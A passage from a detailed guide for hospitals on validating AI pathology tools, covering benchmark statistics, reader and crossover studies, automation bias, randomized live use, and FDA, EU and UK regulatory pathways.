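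This doesn't prove that GPT-5 and PathChat+ are worse than experts by more than 5 points. There were too few cases to tell.

The answers actually came from the same cases, and an analysis that uses this pairing is usually more precise. Lems and colleagues did use a paired test for significance. Suppose that a tool and a pathologist both read 630 cases:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
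| Pathologist right | 438 | 66 |
| Pathologist wrong | 60 | 66 |

The pathologist is right in 80% of cases and the tool in 79%. They are both right or both wrong on 504 cases, which are no help in deciding which of them is better. Only the other 126 matter. The difference is (60 − 66) ÷ 630, or −1.0 points, and the interval extends either way by

1.96 × √(60 + 66 − 6² ÷ 630) ÷ 630 = 3.5 points

The interval therefore runs from −4.4 to +2.5, and the tool passes. If the analyst ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −5.4 to +3.5, and the tool would fail.

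Pairing helps only if the tool and the pathologist tend to find the same cases hard. A rough formula gives the number of cases needed for a tool that is truly as good as the pathologists to have an 80% chance of passing:

cases = 7.85 × share of cases on which only one is right ÷ margin²

If exactly one of the two, the tool or the pathologist, is right on 20% of cases, a test with a 5-point margin needs about 630 cases. If both are 80% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one is right on 32% of cases, and the test needs about 1,000.

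Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so missed cancers need a separate, tighter margin. If that margin is 2 points and only one of the two readers is right on 4% of malignant cases, the formula gives 785 malignant cases. The hospital with 200 stomach cancers a year would need almost four years to collect them. A single hospital is therefore usually better off using absolute limits, and can ask the developer for a non-inferiority test across many hospitals.

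The pathologists' score also depends on who takes part. In DALPHIN, one expert read each case, so a different set of experts might have scored several points higher or lower, and the published intervals don't include this variation. To generalize to pathologists as a group, a study needs several of them to read every case.

### Did the pathologists have the same handicap?

Lems and colleagues acknowledge that DALPHIN covers only part of a pathologist's work. Readers saw preselected regions, and the researchers accepted a case only if routine stains were enough for the diagnosis and the tissue looked characteristic of the disease. Readers were told the type of tissue but got no other standard clinical information. Software marked the free-text answers.

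The comparison is fair in that the pathologists worked under the same limits as the tool. If PathChat+ names the lesion more accurately than a resident who sees the same four pictures, this shows only that it is better at naming lesions from four pictures.

The limits affected the readers more than the models, though. A pathologist at work can move around the slide, order another stain, look up the patient's history or show the case to a colleague. The readers could do none of this, while the models lost much less because most current ones can't take in a whole slide. Because the regions were already chosen, the models also never had to search for the abnormal area, which pathologists do every day. The experts' lead would therefore probably be larger in real work. On the other hand, the readers had no time limit and could consult textbooks, which are easier conditions than those in a busy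 laboratory.

Like PathChat's earlier benchmark scores, the comparison is therefore most relevant to a tool that answers questions about a region the pathologist has picked.

Some details of the study could have biased the comparison. PathChat+'s developers are among the study's authors and ran the model themselves, though other members of the team analyzed the results. Because the reference answers are secret, the larger risk is that the developers know best how to get good answers from their own model. The team ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at a medium reasoning setting, and a higher one might have given better results. Seven readers had also helped collect the cases, and the paper doesn't state that they were kept from reading cases they had supplied. If they weren't, the pathologists' scores may be slightly too high.

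### Newer models

All three DALPHIN models date from 2025. Zhang and colleagues covered newer models in CaseScope and also ran a reader study comparing models with residents and attending pathologists. The attendings are the more useful comparison for a hospital because they sign the reports.

The gap between two models can depend on whether they are given answer options. On the teaching cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led GPT-5.6-sol by 11 points when the models chose from ten options. When they had to name the disease themselves, it led by 21 points (64.2 against 43.5 out of 100, with half credit for a disease of the same family). A pathologist asking about an unfamiliar lesion often has no list of options to give the model.

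Newer models also differ in how many cancers they miss. The table gives each model's average accuracy on ten-option diagnosis questions, and the share of malignant or in situ lesions that it called benign or non-neoplastic in a separate task:

| Model | Teaching cases: accuracy | Missed | Atlas cases: accuracy | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.3% | 11.4% | 68.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.4% | 19.4% | 57.1% | 35.4% |
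| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.0% | 10.3% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.3% | 33.6% | 46.6% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.6-sol was more accurate than Claude Haiku 5.5 on both sets of cases, but it missed almost twice as many of these lesions on the teaching cases. All four models missed more on the atlas cases. These figures aren't directly comparable with DALPHIN's because CaseScope uses different cases and also counts in situ lesions. But they are good evidence that a newer or more accurate model doesn't necessarily miss fewer cancers.

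Anyone can test a newer model on DALPHIN by downloading the images and all 1,757 questions, running the model and submitting its answers for scoring, according to *Digital Pathology AI Copilot Benchmark (DALPHIN)* on Grand Challenge, a website that hosts tests of medical AI. The only models named there are the original three. An undated count on Grand Challenge's *Statistics* page lists 26 participants and 11 to 15 submissions per task. Six submissions per task are presumably the researchers' own, because they posted three models in two formats.

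A hospital can therefore ask a vendor for a DALPHIN score for the exact version on sale. Grand Challenge's *Tissue Recognition Leaderboard* has separate columns for eight subspecialties, including breast and gastrointestinal pathology, which helps a laboratory that needs the tool for only one of them. The vendor should state whether the model answered in sequence or one question at a time, and how often it gave no valid answer. The rules on Grand Challenge's *Submission* page let participants fill in invalid answers on tumor status and behavior before they submit, so a hospital can't tell from the score alone how often the model failed to answer.

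## Study the tool in pathologists' hands and on live cases

DALPHIN scored models and pathologists separately. In a hospital, the pathologist sees the tool's answer and then decides, so patients depend on the combined accuracy of the two, which can be higher or lower than that of either alone. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared a prostate tool with 11 unaided pathologists, and notes that this couldn't show how pathologists would accept, modify or reject its output.

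### How an accurate tool can lower accuracy

A tool mainly changes results in cases where it and the pathologist would disagree. If the pathologist switches to the tool's answer, the result improves when only the tool was right and worsens when only the pathologist was right.

Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer. A pathologist working alone would find 940 of the cancers, the tool finds 950, and their misses are unrelated.

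| Tool's answer | Patients with cancer | Found by the pathologist alone | Found by the pathologist with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 950 | 893 | 916 |
| "No" | 50 | 47 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | 935 |

The tool answers "yes" for 57 cancers that the pathologist would have missed. But the pathologist has learned that most "yes" answers are wrong, as two out of three were in the stomach biopsy example, and accepts only 40% of these, which adds 23 cancers. The tool answers "no" for 50 cancers, 47 of which the pathologist would have found alone. Because of the "no", the pathologist stops looking in 60% of those 47 cases and misses 28 cancers. So a pathologist who finds 94% of cancers alone finds 93.5% when using a tool that finds 95%.

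The same tool would have helped if it had raised fewer false alarms, or if pathologists had been more suspicious when it answered "no". Its effect therefore depends on the laboratory as well as the software.

Checking the tool's answers also takes time. If the tool saves 20 seconds on nine cases out of ten, but the tenth leads to a disagreement that takes five minutes to settle, the average case takes 12 seconds longer.

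### Four ways to study a tool in use

| Design | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The tool runs on live cases, but those treating the patient don't see its output | Accuracy and technical failures on current patients | How pathologists react to the answers |
| Crossover reader study | Pathologists read the same cases with and without the tool, some weeks apart | The tool's effect on diagnoses, time and confidence in a test setting | Behavior under real workload and responsibility |
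| Randomized live use | Chance decides which real cases, pathologists or hospitals get the tool | Its effect on reports, extra stains and delays in routine work | Whether patients end up healthier, unless someone follows them |
| Follow-up of outcomes | Researchers track treatment, complications, recurrence and death in both groups | Benefit or harm to patients | Effects too small or too slow for the study to detect |

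Running them in this order makes sense because both the value of the evidence and the risk to patients increase at each step. A silent trial can't mislead a pathologist, so it is a safe way to find out whether the scanner's files crash the software.

A silent trial still needs a rule for serious disagreements. If the tool flags a cancer in a biopsy that the hospital has reported as benign, for example, a pathologist outside the treating team could review the case soon after sign-out and correct the report if necessary. The trial would count the original report, so the correction wouldn't affect the result.

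### PulmoFoundation on 1,357 consecutive patients

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both a silent trial and a randomized crossover study of PulmoFoundation, a model for lung tissue. Few developers offer both, and a hospital could ask vendors for the same two kinds of study. The results don't apply to a question-answering tool, because PulmoFoundation sorts slides into fixed categories and can't answer typed questions.

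The silent trial ran at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou from October 2024 to November 2025. The software stored its predictions on a research server that the diagnosing pathologists couldn't access. The researchers compared the predictions with the final diagnoses only after the diagnoses were locked, and they didn't retrain or adjust the model during the trial. The model's average AUROC over 11 tasks was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, and its AUROC for telling benign from malignant biopsies was 0.992.

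The trial also showed that PulmoFoundation was worse at predicting from the main tumor whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes when it was tested on new patients. Its AUROC was 0.975 on archived cases but 0.849 on the new patients, and it wrongly predicted spread in 95 of the 300 patients who had none. In live use, those errors could have influenced treatment.

The good results come with several reservations:

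- Nanfang Hospital had also supplied slides for developing the model, and the developers ran the trial. It is evidence about new patients at a familiar hospital, not about a new hospital.
- The researchers excluded 136 of 386 biopsy patients, mostly because nobody could reach a definite diagnosis. That is hard to avoid, since there is nothing to score the tool against. But a tool in use would have given answers for these patients too, so the 0.992 describes the clearer two thirds of biopsies.
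- Some of the case counts are oddly round for consecutive patients, such as 200 adenocarcinomas in one task and 300 patients without nodal spread in another. The researchers may have capped the common diagnoses.

Guo and colleagues also propose letting confident "malignant" predictions replace a second pathologist's review. This would have covered 172 of the 250 biopsies, and all 172 predictions were correct. They set the target of 99% correct in advance but used the same patients to choose a score cutoff that met it. The cutoff was therefore certain to meet the target on these patients and needs testing on new cases. Even if the cutoff had been fixed beforehand, 172 correct predictions would be consistent with a true error rate as high as 1.7%.

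### Reader studies with and without the tool

In a crossover study, every pathologist reads every case twice, once with the tool and once without, so differences in skill and difficulty largely cancel out. The gap between the two readings, called the washout period, gives them time to forget the cases. Half the pathologists should start with the tool and half without it. Otherwise, anything they learn from the first reading favors whichever condition comes second.

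In the PulmoFoundation study, eight pathologists read 658 cases with a four-week washout. Their tasks included choosing between benign and malignant and naming the organ that a tumor had spread from. When they used the tool, they also saw its predicted label, but no explanation or confidence score.

Two smaller studies tested other kinds of help. In *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested LitePath, a model small enough to run on a $249 device. Four pathologists used it to decide whether lung tumors had started in the lung or spread there. In *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested PathSearch, which finds the five most similar slides in an archive but gives no diagnosis.

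| | PulmoFoundation | LitePath | PathSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Cases | 658 | 120 | 50 |
| Who started with the tool | Half, at random | Half | Nobody |
| Accuracy without the tool | 83.2% | 85.4% | 68% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 91.7% | 95.0% | 86% |
| Answers that went from wrong to right | 477 of 5,264 | 67 of 480 | – |
| Answers that went from right to wrong | 32 of 5,264 | 21 of 480 | – |
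| Change in reading time | 18% less | 11–14% less | – |

The PulmoFoundation result is strong in some ways. All eight pathologists improved. Junior pathologists gained 12.5 points on average and senior ones 4.4. The effect was about the same when the researchers used only the first reading of each case, so memory of the cases doesn't explain the improvement.

But six of the eight readers are authors of the paper. According to the paper, readers didn't know the study's hypotheses or how the model was developed. That is hard to reconcile with its list of contributions, which credits one reader with helping to design the study and analyze the results. The readers didn't know the correct diagnoses, but people who helped build a tool may trust it more than others would. The published confidence interval also doesn't account for differences between pathologists, so it is too narrow as a guide to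 results at other hospitals.

PulmoFoundation's label was correct in 97.7% of the 5,264 assisted readings and wrong in only 120. The pathologists who could see the label were right 91.7% of the time. In about 340 readings they gave a wrong diagnosis even though the label on the screen was correct, so ignoring correct labels reduced accuracy far more in this study than following wrong ones did.

For every three wrong answers that LitePath's readers corrected with the tool, they changed one correct answer to a wrong one. The tool may not have caused all of these new errors, because pathologists who reread a slide after a month sometimes change their minds without any help. A study can measure how often this happens by having them read some cases twice without the tool.

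PathSearch is the weakest of the three studies because every reader read the cases unaided first. Most of the improvement came from grading liver cancers, where average accuracy rose from 51% to 81%. The retrieved examples probably came from the same hospital collection as the test cases, so readers may have learned from them how that hospital assigns grades. That would raise agreement with the reference grades without making anyone better at recognizing aggressive tumors. On lymph nodes, one reader's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, a difference of one slide out of 25. It is more worrying that every reader, including this one, became more confident on both tasks.

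### How often pathologists accept wrong answers

Automation bias, or overreliance, is the tendency to follow a computer's wrong advice. An older experiment on liver cancer, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, measured pathologists' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

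| Readers and cases | Accuracy without advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologists, easier liver cancers | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Pathologists, hardest liver cancers | 76% | 94.7% | 31.0% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |

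The liver figures probably overstate the harm. Cases that a model gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so the pathologists might have done badly on them without its advice. The fair comparison is with their unaided accuracy on the same cases.

The PulmoFoundation data allow that comparison. When the displayed label was wrong, pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, they had also been wrong without the tool. The published totals imply that they had been right unaided in about 35 of the 120 readings, and they switched to the wrong label in 12 of these, or about a third.

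The same totals imply that the tool was right and the unaided pathologist wrong in about 800 readings, and that pathologists accepted the correction in about 60% of them. The tool helped overall because these readings were over 20 times as common as those in which the tool was wrong and the unaided pathologist right. The balance would be less favorable at a hospital where the tool made more mistakes or the pathologists made fewer.

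The mammogram experiment partly avoids the problem of hard cases because the researchers planted the errors. They also made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real tool that was wrong that often would presumably lose its users' trust, so the figures show how strong the effect can get rather than its usual strength. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading radiographs, accuracy fell by only 4.8 points overall when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students.

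The most useful experiment for pathology is reported in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025). Eight French pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without a model that graded the lesion and displayed its confidence. With the model, they found 88.8% of invasive cancers, up from 82.7%. Over the 312 readings of slides with cancer, they missed about 35 cancers instead of 54.

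In 19 of those 35 misses, the model missed the cancer too. All 19 came from six slides, some with crushed tissue or awkwardly angled cuts. In five of the 19 readings, the same pathologist had found the cancer without the model. The model reported low confidence on all six slides, but less experienced readers still accepted answers as mild as "low-grade dysplasia". A low-confidence warning therefore isn't enough protection, and a hospital has to test whether its pathologists act on it.

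Reader studies may underestimate how much pathologists over-rely on AI in daily work. According to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, pathologists are particularly prone to overreliance when tired or short of time, but readers in the PulmoFoundation study had no time limit on each case.

A local reader study on archived cases needs enough wrong answers to measure this. A tool that is right 97% of the time gives only about three wrong answers in 100 cases, so the hospital should add cases the tool is known to get wrong and report them separately. It should never add such cases to live care.

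### Articulate Pro, a prostate tool in routine use

In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) studied Paige Prostate at three National Health Service hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. This commercial tool marks suspicious areas and suggests a grade, but doesn't answer typed questions. In the study, called Articulate Pro, pathologists used the tool for 1,049 of 1,613 cases.

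The hospitals introduced the tool in stages. Pathologists first worked without it to provide a baseline. In a later stage, pathologists at two of the hospitals recorded their own diagnosis, then looked at the tool's output and could revise the diagnosis. Finally, pathologists at all three hospitals saw the output while reading the slides.

In the second-look stage, the tool led to a changed diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). Local specialists judged that the changes could have affected care for five patients (1.3%). For example, one patient's diagnosis changed from benign to low-grade cancer, and the patient began regular monitoring.

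These changes took a lot of checking. The study's rules sent 142 of the 386 cases for further review, mostly because the pathologist and the tool disagreed. That is about seven reviews for every changed report and 28 for every change that might matter to the patient. The third hospital abandoned this stage after 11 cases, partly because it took extra time. Routine use wouldn't need such strict rules, but someone would still have to settle the disagreements.

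It's also unclear how many of the 21 changes were improvements. No independent panel decided the correct diagnosis, and the colleague who reviewed a disagreement knew the first pathologist's opinion. In the case of the newly found cancer, the pathologist had noticed the tiny area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a special stain, but expected the tool to flag it. Knowing that a second opinion is coming can change how carefully someone gives the first one, so "before" and "after" diagnoses from the same sitting don't show how the pathologist would have worked without the tool.

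Comparing the final stage with the baseline gives mixed results:

- Reports came out 30 hours sooner on average at one hospital. Another had a similar reduction that could have been due to chance, and the other had no clear change.
- Pathologists at all three hospitals ordered immunohistochemistry for fewer cases. The odds of a case needing it fell by 50% to 67%, after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses.

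The hospitals' results agree, which makes the fall in staining fairly convincing. But the researchers compared different periods and didn't randomize cases, so changes in staffing, workload or habits may explain part of the fall. At one hospital, only two of the pathologists took part in both stages. Fewer stains are a benefit only if the diagnoses stay as accurate, which the study can't establish without an independent reference diagnosis.

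All eight pathologists who answered the final survey said they would use the tool. They ranked its support for a benign diagnosis as its most useful function, which is also where overreliance would be most dangerous. In the second-look stage, 17% to 23% of the cases that the tool had marked as clear were ultimately reported as cancer or as suspicious but inconclusive. Nine of those 11 cases were inconclusive, so the tool missed few definite cancers. Still, its clear results were less reliable than the pathologists seem to have thought.

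### Randomized live use and patient outcomes

Randomization would remove most of the doubt about whether the tool caused the differences seen in a study like Articulate Pro. The tool could run on every case while a computer decided at random whether to show its output to the pathologist. The same pathologists would work with and without the output during the same weeks. A panel that didn't know which cases had the output shown would review a random sample from each group, not only the cases where the tool and the pathologist had disagreed.

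This is feasible for a large hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct reports from 95% to 97%, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group:

7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

Pathologists may carry habits from one group of cases to the other. If they get used to the tool pointing at suspicious areas, they may search less well when it's hidden, which would make the tool look better than it is. Randomizing whole hospitals to start on different dates reduces this problem but requires many more cases.

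Proving a benefit to patients is much harder. Suppose a tool changes care for 1.3% of patients, the upper estimate from Articulate Pro, and one in five of those patients avoids a bad outcome. If 10% of patients would otherwise have that outcome, the rate falls to 9.74%. Detecting a difference this small would take about 200,000 patients in each group. Browning and colleagues didn't assess patient outcomes.

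Most hospitals will therefore have to rely on intermediate results, such as treatment changes, repeat biopsies and corrected reports. They can also follow every patient whose diagnosis changed because of the tool. This can reveal serious harm, but it can't prove a benefit, because nobody knows what would have happened under the original diagnosis.

### What changes when the pathologist asks the questions

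All the tools above give every user the same output, or at least the same kind of output, for a given slide. With a conversational tool, the pathologist chooses the questions, picks the region and decides when to stop. Two pathologists can get different answers about the same patient, so the tool's accuracy depends partly on who is using it.

Testing a tool on answers that pathologists gave earlier doesn't show how they would respond to its advice. In *TeamPath*, Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) collected pathologists' answers and reasoning on benchmark questions, then had their question-answering system check and correct them. Accuracy rose in all five question categories. But the pathologists weren't using the system while they worked, so the study couldn't show whether they would reject good corrections or accept bad ones.

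A crossover study of a conversational tool should therefore record every question, region and answer, with the times. When the final diagnosis is wrong, the record shows what went wrong:

- The pathologist asked about normal tissue, and the cancer was elsewhere on the slide. The tool's answer was correct and still reassuring.
- The question suggested its own answer, such as "This is just inflammation, isn't it?"
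- The tool gave a wrong answer to a fair question about the right region.
- The tool was right, but the pathologist didn't believe it.

Better software would mainly fix the third problem. The others need training, a different screen layout or a tool that searches the slide itself.

Users can also introduce bias by choosing when to stop asking. Suppose a pathologist has the wrong diagnosis in mind and each answer from the tool has a 20% chance of supporting it. If they ask up to three times, rewording the question until an answer supports their diagnosis, the chance of false support is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The study should count how often users repeat a question and record whether they stop at the first answer they like.

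Users also choose when to consult the tool, so the analysis should compare all cases read with access to it against all cases read without access, whether or not anyone typed a question. Comparing the cases where pathologists used the tool with those where they didn't can make a helpful tool look harmful. Suppose they consult it on the hardest 200 of 1,000 cases, which raises their accuracy on those from 70% to 80%, and they are right on 95% of the other 800. The tool raises their overall accuracy from 90% to 92%, but they are still less accurate on the cases where they used it than on the rest.

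Washout is also harder, because if the tool explains how to tell two similar tumors apart, the pathologist may remember the lesson long after forgetting the slide. That is good for patients, but it improves later unaided readings and so hides part of the tool's effect. Half the readers should still start without the tool, and the researchers should report the first readings separately, as Guo and colleagues did.

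The biggest open question is whether fluent explanations make wrong answers more persuasive. The review that describes the mammogram experiment calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A hospital or vendor could test it by adding a third condition in which pathologists see only the tool's short answer. If pathologists accept more wrong answers when they also see an explanation, the explanations are harmful even if users like them.

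## Obtain authorization, sign off locally and monitor

Even a tool that did well in all these studies normally needs a regulator's authorization before its maker can sell it for diagnosis. An authorization covers a particular use of a particular version, based on evidence the maker supplied. It doesn't establish that the tool works in a given laboratory or will still work next year, so the hospital has to check both.

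### What each US status means

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Of the four statuses vendors cite for their products, only 510(k) clearance and De Novo classification allow them to sell a product for diagnosis.

| Status | What it means | What it establishes about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Research use only | The maker offers the product for research, not for diagnosis | Nothing |
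| Breakthrough designation | The FDA thinks the product could improve the diagnosis or treatment of a serious disease, and offers faster review and more advice | Nothing yet |
| 510(k) clearance | The FDA found the product substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale | It is about as safe and effective as the older product for the same use |
| De Novo classification | The FDA accepted a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | There is reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective for the stated use |

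The FDA grants a De Novo request only if the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Each grant creates a new device category, so later products of the same type can apply for 510(k) clearance.

In January 2025, Modella AI announced that PathChat DX, the commercial extension of PathChat, had received an FDA breakthrough designation, but added that this "does not imply FDA clearance or approval". SelectScience's *Modella AI’s generative AI co-pilot PathChat receives FDA breakthrough device designation* (2025) labels another version, PathChat 2a, "research use only".

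PathChat DX still appears to be unauthorized. *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counted seven authorized AI products for whole-slide images up to April 28, 2026, and PathChat DX was not among them. Modella AI doesn't seem to have announced an authorization since. In January 2026, AstraZeneca agreed to buy Modella AI for use in AstraZeneca's cancer drug research, according to Reuters' *AstraZeneca to acquire Modella AI to speed oncology drug research* (2026), so selling a diagnostic tool to hospitals may no longer be Modella AI's main aim.

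None of the seven authorized products answers typed questions. Four are older programs that score special stains, and the other three analyze prostate biopsies.

### The evidence behind Paige Prostate

Paige Prostate received a breakthrough designation in 2019 (MobiHealthNews, *Paige receives FDA De Novo clearance for AI to detect prostate cancer*) and De Novo classification in September 2021. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, is a good example of the evidence behind an authorization.

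The authorized tool has a narrow use. The pathologist reads a slide, decides on "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer", and only then switches the tool on. If the tool classifies the slide as suspicious for cancer, it marks the most suspicious point. It doesn't grade or measure the cancer.

The maker first tested the software alone on 728 slides from different patients. It flagged 302 of the 311 cancers but marked the wrong place on eight of them, so the FDA counted 294 (94.5%) as correct. The software cleared 392 of the 417 benign slides (94.0%). The false-alarm rate was 3.3% on slides from the hospital that supplied the training data and 8.1% on slides from elsewhere. The summary attributes false alarms to blurred scans, pen marks and other artifacts.

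Rescanning a slide could change the answer, even though the software is deterministic. The maker scanned 35 cancer slides and 36 benign ones on three scanners. The tool recognized every cancer each time, but its answer changed on six of the benign slides.

In the main study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer. They read each slide alone and then immediately again with the tool. These are their average results on the cancer slides:

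| Pathologists' answer | Alone | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 75.6% | 80.2% |
| Defer for more information | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| No cancer | 10.5% | 3.2% |

The study counted "defer" as a detected cancer. On that measure, sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 11.4). When the tool led pathologists to change a wrong "no cancer", they changed it to "defer" about four times in five. This is still useful because a deferral leads to a special stain or a second opinion. Specificity changed little, from 88.4% to 89.5%.

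The average gain depends heavily on two pathologists who had found only about three quarters of the cancers on their own and gained 24 and 19 points. The other 14 gained 5.3 points on average, and the two prostate specialists gained 2.9.

Pathologists in this study read each slide first without the tool and then with it, which matches the authorized use. But as in the Articulate Pro study, they knew during the first reading that they would have the tool's help later. This study also left out poorly scanned slides, and about half of its cancers were at most half a millimeter across. Cancers that small are easy to overlook, so the tool had more chances to help than it would in routine work.

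The FDA itself expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%". Pathologists in practice can order special stains, which the study didn't allow. A patient also has many biopsy samples, often 12 to 14, and cancer may be present in several. If pathologists miss 10.5% of cancerous slides and their misses are unrelated, they would miss all three cancerous slides from one patient only 0.1% of the time. (Real misses on one patient are probably related, so the true figure would be higher.)

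FDA authorization covers a particular use of a product, so the product name alone doesn't show what was authorized. In Articulate Pro, Paige Prostate also suggested grades, and in the final stage pathologists saw its output while reading the slides. Neither matches the use the FDA authorized in 2021, so that authorization is not evidence that the grades are accurate.

Results can differ widely between products in the same category. Galen Second Read, a later product from Ibex, received 510(k) clearance in January 2025 based on its similarity to Paige Prostate. It checks only biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. According to Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026), 12 pathologists who used it raised their sensitivity from 90.5% to 93.9%, but their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. Because "substantially equivalent" products aren't necessarily equally accurate, a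 hospital choosing between the two should read both summaries.

The Paige decision also created a regulation, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (eCFR). It requires makers to test how pathologists perform with and without the software, to test the software on more than one scanner, and to describe on the label when it may fail. A hospital can ask any vendor for the same information, even if the product falls outside this category.

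### FDA guidance on decision support and generative AI

Under US law, a tool that a company sells for answering diagnostic questions about tissue images is a device, even if a pathologist checks every answer. Some vendors may argue that their tool needs no authorization because it only makes suggestions to a doctor. The law exempts some decision-support software, but not software intended to analyze medical images, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, counts pathology images as medical images.

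The guidance describes software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary for a report, with a suggested diagnosis for the doctor to review. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for this software unless it also analyzes the image. The same chat tool could fall into either category, depending on whether the user attaches an image.

The FDA has no final rules specific to generative AI devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and comments closed on October 19. The paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so a vendor can't claim to comply with it.

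The paper starts from a problem with any question-answering tool. Users can type anything, so "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" to test in the usual way (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA is therefore considering a process similar to a doctor's training. Makers would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results with real patients' data in a silent trial or clinical study, depending on the risk.

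The proposed benchmarks overlap closely with the tests in earlier sections. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, including stated confidence, repeated runs, reworded questions and the order of inputs. The paper also warns about contamination of public benchmarks. It would have makers test the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone", so a vendor that builds on a general model couldn't simply quote that model's scores.

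The most controversial idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favors this because a study before sale covers only one version at one time, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also sells services to device makers, who would save money under this approach. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, although earlier guidance allowed for it. A hospital that used such a device would have patients among the first in whom errors are discovered. That seems acceptable only if the maker has to fund the monitoring and publish the results.

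The FDA can clear a product that uses a language model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc announced such a clearance in June 2026 for software that talks to patients. But Innolitics describes the software as a conversation built around a fixed protocol, so its clearance is a weak precedent for a tool that writes free-text interpretations of tissue.

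### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers software that analyzes tissue images for diagnosis. It has four risk classes, and cancer diagnostics normally belong to class C, the second highest. Before the maker of a class C product can apply the CE mark, a notified body (an independent organization appointed by a national authority) has to assess the evidence.

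Some CE marks are still based on older, weaker rules. Makers could certify most diagnostic software themselves under the previous directive, and the EU lets older class C products stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions. A hospital should therefore ask to see the notified body's certificate. If there isn't one, the CE mark may be based only on the maker's own assessment.

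The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. Diagnostic software counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical and diagnostic devices. These tools are still subject to the diagnostic regulation during the delay.

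The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device. Makers have to register products with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, but registration doesn't mean the agency has assessed a tool's accuracy. Great Britain still lets makers certify many diagnostic products themselves and accepts many CE-marked products, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In England, the health service's DCB0160 standard also requires hospitals to assess the risks of new clinical software and name a clinician responsible for its safety.

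### When nobody has submitted the tool as a device

A pathologist can paste a tissue image into ChatGPT or Claude. A company that doesn't offer its assistant for diagnosis has no duty to give a regulator evidence for that use. Responsibility then falls mainly on the pathologist who signs the report and the laboratory that permits the practice. Courts have not settled how to divide the blame for a harmful answer, but having followed the AI's suggestion is unlikely to be much of a defense.

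A hospital takes on more responsibility if it builds its own tool by adding a prompt and an image viewer to a general model. Because it has chosen the medical purpose, it may have to meet a manufacturer's duties. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The EU does allow hospitals to make diagnostic devices for their own use, under conditions that include having a quality system and not transferring the devices to other institutions.

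Sevim, Hajar and Sonawane (2026) report that professional use of general assistants for diagnosis is discouraged because of limited performance, privacy risks and the lack of clinical validation. The performance concern is getting weaker, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right more than twice as often in CaseScope as the pathology model Patho-R1. Privacy and validation remain good reasons. Even if an assistant scores well on a benchmark, the hospital still needs permission to upload patients' images and evidence of how often the assistant misses cancers there.

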